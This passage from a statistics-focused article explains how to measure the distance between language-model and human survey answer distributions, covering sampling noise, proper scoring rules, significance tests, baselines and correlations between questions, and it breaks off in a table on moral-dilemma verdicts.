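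The approach also extends beyond surveys. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes Chiron, a model trained on 63 social science studies and tested on 15 others. Its average error in predicting the distribution of people's responses was 0.076 on a normalised scale. The general-purpose models it was compared with, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had errors of 0.125 to 0.164. These figures can't be converted into *SimBench* scores, but they suggest that specialised training still gives an advantage over recent general-purpose models.

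### Evidence from related questions

New topics remain the hardest case, and they are also where a forecast would be most useful, since nobody needs a model to predict a survey that already exists. Pham, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-based Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models*, designed a method called Evi-DA for them. For a given country and question, it works like this:

1. Software finds up to ten World Values Survey questions with similar wording and looks up how people in that country answered them.
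2. Each answer to those questions comes with a profile of the people who chose it. The profile rates them low, medium or high on eight values, such as autonomy, equality and respect for authority.
3. The model predicts a profile for each answer to the new question.
4. Using the profiles and the real survey results, the model writes down percentages for the new question.

Pham and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct profiles, accurate percentages and a valid format. They tested six open models on 2,203 Pew questions from GlobalOpinionQA and on 200 questions from 2025 about subjects that the World Values Survey doesn't cover, such as music, cuisine and technology. The table shows average Jensen-Shannon divergences from people's answers.

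| Method | GlobalOpinionQA | New subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Token probabilities after training with KL | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Stated percentages | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Evi-DA without training | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Evi-DA with training | 0.16 | 0.23 |

Every method did worse on the new subjects, but Evi-DA still had the lowest divergence. Almost all of its advantage there came from the evidence and profiles in the prompt. Training lowered the average divergence by only 0.01 and made two of the six models worse. For one of them, Llama 3 8B, divergence rose from 0.23 to 0.28, while plain KL training of its token probabilities reached 0.18.

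Using the survey evidence and the profiles together seems to work better than using either alone. Without the survey evidence, the average rose to 0.44, worse than asking for percentages directly. Without the profiles, the six models averaged 0.34 (the paper prints 0.40, which doesn't match its own figures). Some countries also remained much harder than others. For Qwen3-32B on the new subjects, training reduced the divergence from 0.23 to 0.12 for the United States and from 0.43 to 0.31 for Vietnam.

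Pham and colleagues don't include a uniform baseline in these comparisons, which makes it harder to judge whether 0.23 is a good score. If the figures are base-2 divergences, as the paper indicates, it is not. A uniform guess gets 0.23 on a four-option question when 80% of people choose one answer and the rest split evenly, and it gets a better score whenever people are more divided. If the figures are mislabeled Jensen-Shannon distances, 0.23 is respectable, a little worse than model A's score on the traffic question.

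## When is a distance larger than noise?

Two groups of people picked at random from the same town will almost never choose each answer in exactly the same proportions. A perfect model won't match the town exactly either, if a researcher estimates the model's or the town's distribution from a limited sample. Because a distance can't be negative, averaging over questions doesn't cancel out these errors, so even a perfect model scores above zero.

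### How much distance does sampling produce?

Suppose *n* residents answer the Sunday traffic question. Their share for option *k* misses the town's true share by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{P(k)(1-P(k))/n}$. Unless *n* is small, this error roughly follows a normal distribution, whose average absolute size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Half the sum over all the options is the expected TVD between the true shares P and the sample's shares $\hat{P}$:

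$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{TVD}(P,\hat{P})\big] \approx \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sum_k \sqrt{\frac{P(k)\,(1-P(k))}{n}}$$

For the residents' shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the values of $\sqrt{P(k)(1-P(k))}$ are 0.490, 0.458, 0.400 and 0.300, which add up to 1.648. The expected TVD is therefore about $0.658/\sqrt{n}$:

| Answers | Expected TVD from the true shares |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.120 |
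| 100 | 0.066 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 |

Halving the noise takes four times as many answers. The same figures apply to *n* answers from a model whose distribution matches the town's. If both the town and the model are sampled, with $n_1$ residents and $n_2$ model answers, $1/n$ becomes $1/n_1 + 1/n_2$. With 1,000 residents and 100 model answers, the expected TVD is 0.069, and nearly all of it comes from the smaller sample.

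Questions with more options are noisier. If people divide evenly over *m* options, the expected TVD with *n* answers is about $0.40\sqrt{(m-1)/n}$. With 100 answers, that is 0.04 for a yes/no question, 0.07 for four options and 0.12 for ten. An even split is the noisiest case, so questions that divide people are noisier than questions on which they agree.

Meister and colleagues measured this noise for their 30-answer lists by drawing 30 answers from people's real distribution on each question and computing the TVD between the draws and that distribution. The average, which they call the "discretization error", was 0.115, close to the 0.120 that the formula gives for the traffic question.

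Subtracting 0.115 from a model's score would overcorrect, because noise adds less to a distance that is already large. Models A, B and U all have a TVD of 0.20 from the residents. Estimating their distributions from 30 answers would raise their average measured TVD to about 0.25 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.23 for U, so noise adds 0.03 to 0.06.

This puts the "knowledge-to-simulation gap" in a different light. GPT-4's lists were 0.049 further from people than its stated percentages were, and the difference was 0.055 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.027 for GPT-3.5. Sampling noise could account for all of these. It probably can't account for the differences of 0.084 for Llama 3 70B and 0.099 for Claude 3 Opus. (A model that balances its list as it writes would have less noise than independent draws, so the noise may explain less than this in practice.)

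Noise in the human data affects every readout. If a group's true tastes in *NYT Book Opinions* were spread like the residents' answers, a forecast that matched them exactly would still have an expected TVD of 0.155 from the group's 18 or so ratings of each book. The uniform baseline's TVD is 0.223, so on that assumption the largest improvement a model could be expected to make is about 0.068. The best model improved on the baseline by 0.016, roughly a quarter of that.

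### Weights and small groups

Survey weights add noise because they make some respondents count more than others. A standard approximation replaces *n* with an effective sample size, which for weights that sum to one is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_h w_h^2}$$

If 20% of a survey's 1,000 respondents are young, in a country where the true figure is 30%, weighting them up to 30% reduces the effective sample only slightly, to 941. If only 5% are young, the effective sample falls to 432, and the expected TVD on a question like the traffic one rises from 0.021 to 0.032.

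Sampling noise is larger for small groups. For a group of 25 people, the expected total variation distance from sampling alone is 0.13. A study that ranks demographic groups by their distance from a model will therefore tend to place small groups farthest away, even if the model represents every group equally well.

In their study of religious belief, Czolgowski and Iyasele dropped nine of their 72 demographic groups because each had fewer than 10 people. For the others, they calculated 95% confidence intervals for the Wasserstein distance. The intervals were about 0.30 wide for groups of around 10 people and less than 0.05 wide for groups of more than 300. When they chose each model's five worst groups for further training, they ranked groups by the lower end of the interval, so that a noisy estimate alone could not put a group among the five.

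### When the wrong forecast scores better

With few respondents, some distances also give a better expected score to a forecast that is wrong. The simplest case is a yes/no question with a single respondent. Let *p* be the true share of the population that would answer "yes" and *q* the model's forecast. If the respondent answers "yes", the forecast is off by 1 − *q*, and if the answer is "no", it is off by *q*. The expected absolute error is

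$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + q(1-2p)$$

The expected absolute error is a straight line in the forecast *q*, so it is lowest at one end. The best forecast is 100% if *p* is above one half and 0% if *p* is below. When 60% of people would say "yes", forecasting 60% has an expected error of 0.48, while forecasting 100% has an expected error of 0.40. On a yes/no question, TVD and Wasserstein distance both equal this absolute error.

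Squaring the error solves the problem:

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the lowest expected score is at *q* = *p*.

The same thing happens with four options. Here are three forecasts for the traffic question, each scored against one randomly chosen resident:

| Score | The town's true shares | Always "somewhat support" (model C) | Always "strongly support" |
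|---|---|---|---|
| Expected TVD | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.60** |
| Expected Wasserstein distance | 0.36 | **0.27** | 0.33 |
| Expected squared error | **0.70** | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Expected squared cumulative distance | **0.54** | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Expected KL, bits | **1.85** | infinite | infinite |

TVD gives the best score to a forecast that puts everything on the most common answer, and Wasserstein to one that puts everything on the median answer, so both score a model with no disagreement better than one that describes the town perfectly. Squared error, $\sum_k (P(k)-Q(k))^2$, and KL with people's shares as the first argument give the true shares the best score. So does the **squared cumulative distance**, $\sum_k (F_P(k)-F_Q(k))^2$, which squares the gap at each boundary of an ordered scale, whereas Wasserstein uses its absolute value.

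Weather forecasters have dealt with this problem for decades, because each day gives them only one outcome to check a forecast against. They solve it with **proper scoring rules**. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe, and as strictly proper if any other report makes their expected score worse.

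Gneiting and Raftery list three strictly proper rules that correspond to the three scores above. The Brier score gives squared error, the logarithmic score gives KL with the true distribution first, and the continuous ranked probability score gives the squared cumulative distance. A later review, *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), also describes the continuous ranked probability score as strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery give the "linear score" as an example of an improper rule. A forecaster's linear score is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, which encourages them to overstate the probability of the most likely outcome. With one respondent, TVD equals one minus the linear score.

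*Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) calls a distance "*k*-proper" if, when *k* observations, such as survey answers, come from some true distribution, that distribution has the lowest expected distance from them. Every distance derived from a proper scoring rule, including squared error, the squared cumulative distance and KL, is *k*-proper for every *k*. The paper's formula for KL puts the model's distribution first, but the logarithmic score corresponds to the opposite order.

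Wasserstein distance generally fails the test. In one example from Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, the true distribution is spread evenly from 0 to 1. With a single observation, the true distribution has an expected Wasserstein distance of 1/3 from the observation, while a model that puts everything at 0.5 has 1/4. In simulations, a model concentrated on *k* points scored better than the true distribution with up to 25 observations. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues conclude that the measure favors models whose output is too narrow. Hellinger distance and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, also fail in general. All three become proper as the number of observations grows without limit.

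Jensen-Shannon distance has the same weakness. With one respondent and a true share of 60%, a forecast of 60% has an expected distance of 0.54, against 0.40 for a forecast of 100%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which omits the square root, favors a less extreme forecast of about 66%.

Sampling noise matters little for a national poll with thousands of respondents, but it can matter for small groups and rare answers. If 97% of a population would say "yes" and 20 people answer, the correct forecast of 97% has an expected error of 0.033, while a forecast of 100% has a lower one, 0.030. The difference is tiny, but on every question of this kind it favours models whose answers vary too little, and post-trained models already have this problem.

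Thorarinsdottir and colleagues recommend ranking models by a *k*-proper distance, which also has a practical advantage. With *n* respondents, the expected squared error is the true squared error plus $(1-\sum_k P(k)^2)/n$. For the traffic question with 100 residents, the second term is 0.007 for every model, so on average it doesn't change the ranking. On an ordered scale, the squared cumulative distance has the same advantage. It ranks the traffic models in the same order as Wasserstein, with 0.04 for A, 0.085 for U, 0.12 for B and 0.26 for C.

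These distances don't remove the noise from sampling the *model*, which is larger for models with more varied answers. Model C gives the same answer every time, so 30 samples describe it perfectly. Researchers comparing a narrow model with a varied one should therefore collect enough answers to make this noise negligible.

Dividing by a baseline's score, as *SimBench* does with TVD, doesn't make an improper measure proper. Gneiting and Raftery point out that such "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, though for the Brier score, at least, the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible over many forecasts.

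### Testing whether two distributions differ

*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (Hong, Caldas and Liu, 2025) argues that a distance is hard to interpret by itself, because nobody has established what value counts as large and the choice of distance measure is arbitrary. It proposes a statistical test of whether the model's answers and people's answers could have come from the same distribution.

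Their main method is a **permutation test**:

1. Compute a statistic that measures how far each group's answer counts are from what one would expect if both groups shared the same distribution. Hong and colleagues use a version of the chi-square statistic.
2. Pool all the answers, from people and the model, and deal them out at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the statistic again for the shuffled groups, and repeat many times.
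4. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles with a larger statistic than the real data. If it is below 5%, reject the idea that the two distributions are equal.

As a check, they also ran the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. This rejects equality when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds a threshold, which at the 5% level is

$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2}{n_1 n_2}}$$

GPT-3.5-Turbo was prompted to answer 498 contentious OpinionQA questions as a member of a demographic group, for instance "as if you were from the region northeast". For every group, on at least 75% of the questions, the permutation test rejected the hypothesis that the model's answers matched people's. A model that matched people perfectly would fail the test on about 5% of questions by chance.

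Rejections were more common where people disagreed more. The permutation test led to a rejection for around 35% of groups on the questions with the most agreement and for 100% on the most divided ones. On the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the share rose from around 20% to about 100%. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model struggles with diverse opinions. But a model whose answers vary too little would produce this pattern anyway. For example, if it always gave the most common answer, it would be off by 0.05 where 95% of people agree and by 0.40 where 60% do.

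Choosing a test also means choosing a distance, because each test statistic is itself a distance. Kolmogorov-Smirnov, unlike chi-square, takes the order of the answers into account. Its usual threshold assumes a continuous scale, so with only a few answer options the test rejects the null hypothesis less often than it should.

A more serious objection is that the result depends on the sample size as well as the model. Model A's largest cumulative gap from the residents is 0.20. With 1,000 residents and 30 model answers, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold is 0.25, so a typical sample from model A passes. With 100 model answers, the threshold is 0.14 and model A fails. With 10,000 answers on each side, the threshold is 0.019, so even a model with a gap of 0.02 would usually fail, though most researchers would be very happy with a gap that small. No model matches a population exactly, so any model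 will fail if the sample is large enough.

Small samples cause the opposite error. A group of 20 respondents may produce few rejections because the test can detect only a very large gap, so a low rejection rate is poor evidence that a model represents the group well. Comparing rejection rates between groups of different sizes is unreliable for the same reason.

A significance test can establish that a measured gap isn't just noise, but not that it is big enough to matter. To assess that, a researcher can choose a tolerance before seeing the results, such as a TVD of 0.05, and check whether the whole confidence interval lies below it. Choosing the tolerance requires a judgement about how accurate the model needs to be, which a *p*-value doesn't provide.

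### What to compare a score with

A simple statistical prediction is often much harder to beat than the uniform baseline. For example, one could use the national result to predict a group's opinions. Since the Wasserstein distance is symmetric, this would score 0.949 on average in Santurkar and colleagues' data, the same score that the average group gets when compared with the whole public. A model prompted to speak for Democrats or widowed people adds something only if it predicts their opinions better than the national result does, at least where national results already exist.

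*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) is a good example of a study with strong reference points. In it, 37 language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, filled in a questionnaire as Lithuanian employees. The human data came from 263 real employees who had answered 68 questions about their work and their attitudes to change. Each model received profiles of 100 of these people, with details such as age, role and education, but not their answers.

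The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. It isn't a single distance. A quarter of it depends on the Jensen-Shannon divergence for each question, and the rest depends on how answers to different questions relate and how groups differ. These are the main reference points:

| Source of the 100 sets of answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Best language model | 0.81 |
| Gaussian copula fitted to the other 163 employees | 0.82 |
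| The same 100 employees' real answers | 0.89 |

A Gaussian copula is a statistical model that reproduces the distribution of answers to each question and the correlations between questions. It involves no language model, and in this test it was not given the answers of the 100 people it simulated. The best of the 37 language models did only about as well. The comparison is a little unfair, because the copula needs other people's answers to the same questionnaire, and a researcher with a new questionnaire has none. But without the copula as a baseline, a score of 0.81 out of 1 would have looked more impressive than it is.

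The last row is a **human ceiling**, an estimate of the best score possible given the noise in the data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also calculated a ceiling the usual way, by scoring a held-out fifth of the employees against the rest. The best model came close to that ceiling of about 0.83, but the held-out group had only 53 people, so its answers were noisier than those of a sample of 100. The last row uses the real answers of the 100 employees, which better matches the models' sample size. This ceiling may be slightly too high because those 100 people are also among the 263 they are compared with.

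### One half of the people against the other

Comparing two halves of a human sample is the most common way to estimate a ceiling, but a model can exceed that ceiling. If 1,000 people answer the traffic question, two random halves have an expected TVD of 0.042 from each other. A model that matched the town's true shares would have an expected TVD of only 0.021 from the full sample, because the model's shares have no sampling noise and the full sample is twice as large as each half.

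The difference matters most when very few people judge each item, as in the *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*. Annotators sorted extracts from speeches into ten categories of solidarity or anti-solidarity with migrants. For extracts with at least three annotators, the researchers turned their votes into a distribution. They did the same with the votes of three open models, and compared the two. (These are judgements about what a speaker expressed, not the annotators' own opinions, but the measurement problem is the same.)

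| Comparison with the human distribution | TVD |
|---|---|
| Other human annotators, averaged over ten random splits | 0.45 |
| Three-model ensemble | 0.49 |
| Each model alone, with 100% on its chosen label | 0.57–0.59 |
| Models' labels shuffled between extracts | 0.75 |

The ensemble's TVD of 0.49 is close to the human figure of 0.45, although it would be very poor for a national poll. The shuffled figure is much higher, at 0.75, which confirms that the models respond to what the speeches contain. The ensemble closes 87% of the gap between the shuffled and human figures. The researchers conclude that strong models reproduce human-like patterns of disagreement.

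That may be too generous, because 0.45 is not the lowest possible score. Suppose a researcher splits four residents' answers to the traffic question into two pairs. The expected TVD between the pairs is 0.56, but a forecast of the town's true shares has an expected TVD of only 0.34 from all four answers. A model that knew exactly how annotators tend to divide on each speech could therefore score well below 0.45. The ensemble also has an advantage over the single models that has little to do with understanding disagreement, because it can split its three votes between answers and a single model has only one vote.

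More people per item would make the ceiling easier to interpret. In Suh and colleagues' Pew data, the fresh sample's distance is only 0.031, so the trained model's distance of 0.094 can't be mostly noise.

### What a confidence interval covers

Researchers usually calculate confidence intervals for these scores by **bootstrapping**. They draw a new sample of the same size from their own data, with replacement, so some items appear twice and others not at all. They recompute the score, repeat this 1,000 times or more, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The meaning of the interval depends on what they resample:

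| Resampled | Held fixed | How far the score might move with |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Questions and model answers | Different people from the same population |
| Questions | Model and survey | Different questions of the same kind |
| Model answers | Questions and respondents | Another run of the same prompt |

Czolgowski and Iyasele resampled respondents and treated each model's 100 answers as fixed. That is reasonable for a model that gives the same answer 90% of the time, but it leaves out some noise for models with more varied answers. Their intervals also can't reflect how much the distance varies between questions, since they used only one question.

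Resampling respondents gives a very narrow interval when a poll is large, even if the study has few questions. Suppose a model's TVD varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.12. With 100 questions, the average has a 95% interval of about ±0.024, however many people answered each one. A claim about a model's closeness to people in general should use this wider interval. If the study scores six groups on each question, it should resample whole questions. Treating the 600 results as independent would wrongly shrink the interval to ±0.010, because a question that is hard for one group is often hard for the others.

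To compare two models, researchers should use a paired bootstrap, which scores both on the same resampled items and gives an interval for the difference. The German study does this for classification accuracy, with 10,000 resamples. The same items are often hard for both models, and pairing removes that shared variation from the difference. Meister and colleagues report 0.226 ± 0.006 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.229 ± 0.006 for GPT-4. We can't rank one above the other from these separate intervals, but only a paired comparison could properly test whether the two models differ.

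Noise biases a measured distance upward, and bootstrapping respondents increases that bias because each resample adds more noise. If a model matches the town exactly and 100 residents answer, the measured TVD will be about 0.066 and the bootstrapped values will average about 0.09. The bootstrap interval will almost never reach zero, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of a real difference. A permutation test can provide that evidence, because shuffling the answers shows how large the distance would be if there were no difference.

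## What do question-by-question distances miss?

Scoring each question separately and then averaging the scores misses how a person's answers to different questions are related. A model can match people exactly on every question and still combine answers in ways that few people do.

### Two questions with the right percentages

Suppose the town also asks whether to build more cycle lanes, and sorts the answers to the Sunday traffic question into support and oppose. The closure has the support of 70% of residents, and 60% want the lanes:

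| Residents | Want lanes | Don't want lanes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support closure | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Oppose closure | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |

A model answers the two questions in separate conversations and gets both percentages right:

| Model | Want lanes | Don't want lanes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support closure | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Oppose closure | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
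| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |

Every distance is zero on both questions, but the correlation between the two answers is 0.58 for residents and 0 for the model. A council that relied on the model would expect 12% of residents to oppose both plans, but 25% do. If we treat the four combinations of answers as the options of a single question, the TVD is 0.26.

The separate percentages only loosely limit the overlap. If shares *a* and *b* answer "yes" to two questions, the share that answers "yes" to both can be anything from max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) to the smaller of *a* and *b*. For shares of 60% and 70%, that range is 30% to 60%.

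Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, give an example from a 2019 Pew survey. Given how many people had credit-card debt and how many had a car loan, the share with both could have been anywhere from 0 to 40.6%. It was 28.0%. Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer, estimated the share at 16.1% when it predicted each answer from the ones before it. Part of this error may come from Jev's estimate of the car-loan share, which was off by 10 points.

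Predicting the two debts in the opposite order moved 8.8% of the probability to different combinations. People's combined answers have only one distribution, so by the triangle inequality the prediction from at least one of the orders must have a TVD of 0.044 or more from it. A researcher can run this check without knowing how people answered the later questions.

The problem also affects Meister and colleagues' suggestion of drawing simulated answers from a model's stated percentages. Drawing each answer independently removes any correlation between questions, except by chance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tried this with the real percentages from their survey of Lithuanian employees. The simulated answers scored 0.99 out of 1 for the distribution of answers and 0.00 for the pattern of correlations.

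### Correlations across conversations

To measure correlations between a model's answers, a researcher must group the answers, as a survey groups them by respondent. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave the model a whole questionnaire in each conversation and treated each conversation as a respondent.

The questionnaire had 143 prompts from the World Values Survey, in English, German and Czech. Libovický left out questions about income, health and personal experience, and made others less personal, for instance by changing "your life" to "human life". The models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, EuroLLM 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They answered with either a number alone or a step-by-step justification followed by a number, using greedy decoding or sampling at temperature 0.7. The human data came from the United States, Britain, Czechia, Germany, Iran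 and China.

Two of the three measures treat questions separately. One is KL, and the other is the mean squared difference (MSD) between the model's and people's average answers, with each scale running from 0 to 1. The third is the **self-correlation distance**. It starts from a table *C* of the correlations between every pair of questions, computed across respondents for people and across conversations for a model. The distance between two such tables is

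$$\lVert C_{\text{model}} - C_{\text{people}} \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \big(C_{\text{model}}(i,j) - C_{\text{people}}(i,j)\big)^2}$$

For the closure and the cycle lanes, this gives 0.82. The paper reports a size of 1.66 for the American table, where size is the same formula with zeros in place of the second table. But the table covers 143 questions, and the 1s on its diagonal alone would give about 12. The paper must therefore also apply some scaling that it doesn't describe, so its values are comparable only with one another.

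These are the results for English prompts and American respondents:

| Model | Answer | MSD, greedy | MSD, sampled | KL, greedy | KL, sampled | Self-correlation distance, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Number only | 0.098 | 0.073 | 1.71 | 2.99 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3 | Step by step | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.68 | 1.47 | 1.29 |
| Mistral | Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 | 1.80 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
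| Mistral | Step by step | 0.188 | 0.022 | 1.95 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| EuroLLM | Number only | 0.165 | 0.059 | 1.91 | 0.72 | 1.56 |
| EuroLLM | Step by step | 0.130 | 0.125 | 1.76 | 0.97 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Number only | 0.082 | 0.074 | 1.66 | 1.27 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Step by step | 0.199 | 0.062 | 1.60 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

Sampling lowered the MSD in all eight rows and the KL in seven, although the text of Libovický's paper describes the KL as often higher with sampling. With German prompts, sampling raised the KL in three of the eight setups. Step-by-step answers brought three of the four models closer to Americans on both measures with sampling, but had mixed effects on the MSD with greedy decoding. Prompting in the country's own language was only weakly related to any of the measures.

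Mistral with sampled step-by-step answers scores very well on the first two measures. Its MSD of 0.022 is within the range between pairs of Western countries (0.009 to 0.024), and its KL of 0.26 is just above theirs (0.07 to 0.22). But its self-correlation distance is 1.62, while no two of the six countries are more than 0.95 apart. Mistral's correlations are too strong: the size of its correlation table is 2.80, compared with 1.66 for the Americans. This means that a simulated respondent's answers are much easier to predict from one another than a real person's.

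A model with no correlations at all would be at most 1.66 from Americans, if the paper scales sizes and distances in the same way. Mistral's distance of 1.62 is only slightly smaller, and two of the other setups are further away than 1.66. Chance correlations inflate all these distances somewhat. With 100 conversations, answers to two unrelated questions typically have a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative, compared with 0.02 for the 2,596 Americans in the survey.

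The distances between countries show another limitation of the measure:

| Countries | MSD | KL, each direction | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | 0.009 | 0.07, 0.15 | 0.79 |
| United States and Iran | 0.046 | 0.34, 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Germany and China | 0.049 | 0.32, 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Germany and Iran | 0.069 | 0.36, 0.44 | 0.66 |

Germany and Iran are the furthest apart of any pair in their answers, yet nearly the closest in their correlations. Germany, Iran and China have the weakest correlations of the six countries, and two tables of weak correlations can't be far apart, even if their patterns differ. The same is true of two flat answer distributions.

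The measures also rank the setups differently. Across all models, languages and countries, the correlation between MSD and KL was only 0.465, ranging from 0.276 for Llama to 0.832 for Mistral. The self-correlation distance correlated at −0.389 with MSD and −0.083 with KL. Libovický concludes that matching people's answers and matching the correlations between those answers can conflict. However, the self-correlation distance's correlation with MSD is negative for Mistral (−0.657) and Llama (−0.368) but positive for EuroLLM and Qwen, so the conflict isn't a general rule.

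Libovický recommends step-by-step answers, at least 100 samples and several measures. MSD settled after about 100 samples and KL divergence after several hundred, but most earlier studies had used one to ten.

These models are small and old, but the excessive correlations persist in newer ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 47 chat models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on their employee questionnaire. The average correlation between two questions was 0.22 among the employees and 0.36 for the median model. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) also found that models produce a stronger link between attitudes and behaviour than people do.

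### Correlations across groups

Williams and colleagues measured correlations between the average answers of demographic groups. They compared three versions of Phi-3-mini: one with no group named in the prompt, one prompted to answer as a member of each of ten groups, and the Reddit-trained OpinionGPT.

For single questions, they measured the average distance between the model's answers and a group's, using Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and TVD for the rest. For the joint measure, they took each group's average answer to each of the 175 ordered questions and computed the correlation between every pair of questions across the ten groups. They then compared the model's correlations with people's in two ways. The "pattern" score is the correlation between the two lists of correlations, which shows whether the same pairs of questions are correlated in both. The root-mean-square error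 (RMSE) between the lists also depends on how strong the correlations are. They repeated the analysis after combining the questions into 12 topics.

| | Average distance | Pattern, questions | RMSE, questions | Pattern, topics | RMSE, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.198 | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Group named in prompt | 0.219 | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| People's averages, shuffled between groups | – | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
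| Half of the people against the other half | – | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

OpinionGPT came closer to people on single questions in all but two groups, but naming the group in the prompt reproduced the pattern of correlations better. Improving on one measure evidently doesn't guarantee improving on the other. This doesn't establish a trade-off, since the study compares only two ways of steering one small model, and OpinionGPT had the lower RMSE at the level of questions. Both methods were very far from the split-half ceiling.

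Correlations between group averages are often much stronger than correlations between individuals, and can even have the opposite sign. Ten is also a small number of groups, particularly as they overlap (a conservative German woman belongs to three). Correlations also don't measure the size of the differences between groups, so a model that roughly doubled those differences, as post-trained models did in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, could still get a perfect score.

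### Training for both

Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, trained two models on a European survey of values and an international survey of teachers. Training on one question at a time reproduced the share of people giving each answer fairly well, but left answers to different questions too weakly related. Training the models to answer in sequence, with their earlier answers in view, made the strength of these relationships much more realistic but made the answer shares less accurate in 11 of 12 tests.

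On the European survey, sequential training even increased the Jensen-Shannon divergence between combinations of answers. This can happen because a distance between combinations also counts errors in the answer shares for each question, so researchers need both the combined and question-by-question distances to find the source of the error.

Huang and colleagues' remedy resembles survey weighting. They generate complete simulated respondents with a model trained on whole questionnaires, then weight those respondents so that the share choosing each answer matches the single-question model's predictions. This method had the lowest divergence for combinations of answers in all 12 tests. When they tested one model on familiar questions in new countries, the divergence was 0.009, compared with 0.039 for single-question training and 0.049 for sequential training.

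### What the average hides

Even when only single questions matter, an average can hide what went wrong. Wu and Xiao report the share of people who chose the first of two answers to six questions, along with Jev's predictions:

| Question | People (%) | Jev (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a retirement account | 56.4 | 69.7 | +13.3 |
| Having medical debt | 30.0 | 32.0 | +2.0 |
| Public education in 2050 | 44.7 | 28.7 | −16.0 |
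| Political division in 2050 | 70.0 | 76.7 | +6.7 |
| Whether men and women are similar as parents | 33.5 | 57.0 | +23.5 |
| Whether men and women are similar at work | 63.3 | 61.3 | −1.9 |

The average signed error is +4.6 points, because negative errors offset some of the positive ones. Errors can also offset each other in studies that combine answers into a single left–right score, so a model that is too liberal on one issue and too conservative on another can look moderate.

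Distances can't cancel in this way. With two answers, TVD is the size of the error, and its average here is 0.106, or 10.6 points. Jev was nearly right on two questions and badly wrong on others, but a model that was off by 10.6 points on every question would get the same average. Squaring the errors, averaging them and taking the square root gives 13.2 points for Jev and 10.6 for the steadier model. Jev's largest error, 23.5 points, shows the difference more plainly, as does the share of questions where its error was above 10 points, three out of six.

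Averaging over people can hide even more. The question about similarity at work has the smallest error in the table, but when Wu and Xiao asked about women who said traditional values described them well, Jev predicted 19.7% and the survey found 62.4%. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026) describes a similar result from the survey company Verasight. Simulated samples came within four percentage points of the overall results on common political questions, despite many errors for subgroups.

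A paper can reveal most of this by reporting signed errors alongside distances, a breakdown by topic and group, and the distance that 90% of questions fall below. Naming the worst questions also helps, but the largest distance needs some caution when samples are small, because it often reflects sampling error as well as poor prediction.

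## What do the scores show on moral dilemmas?

Studies of moral dilemmas often allow only two verdicts: what the person did was acceptable, or it wasn't. This simplifies the choice of distance. If a share *p* of people and a share *q* of a model's answers say "acceptable", any excess on one verdict is an equal shortfall on the other, so

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|p-q| + |(1-p)-(1-q)|\big) = |p-q|$$

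With two options the Wasserstein distance equals TVD, so it no longer matters which of the two a researcher picks. KL and Jensen-Shannon still treat equal gaps differently:

| Share answering "acceptable" | TVD and Wasserstein | KL(P‖Q), bits | Jensen-Shannon distance, base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People 50%, model 60% | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.085 |
| People 1%, model 11% | 0.10 | 0.117 | 0.193 |

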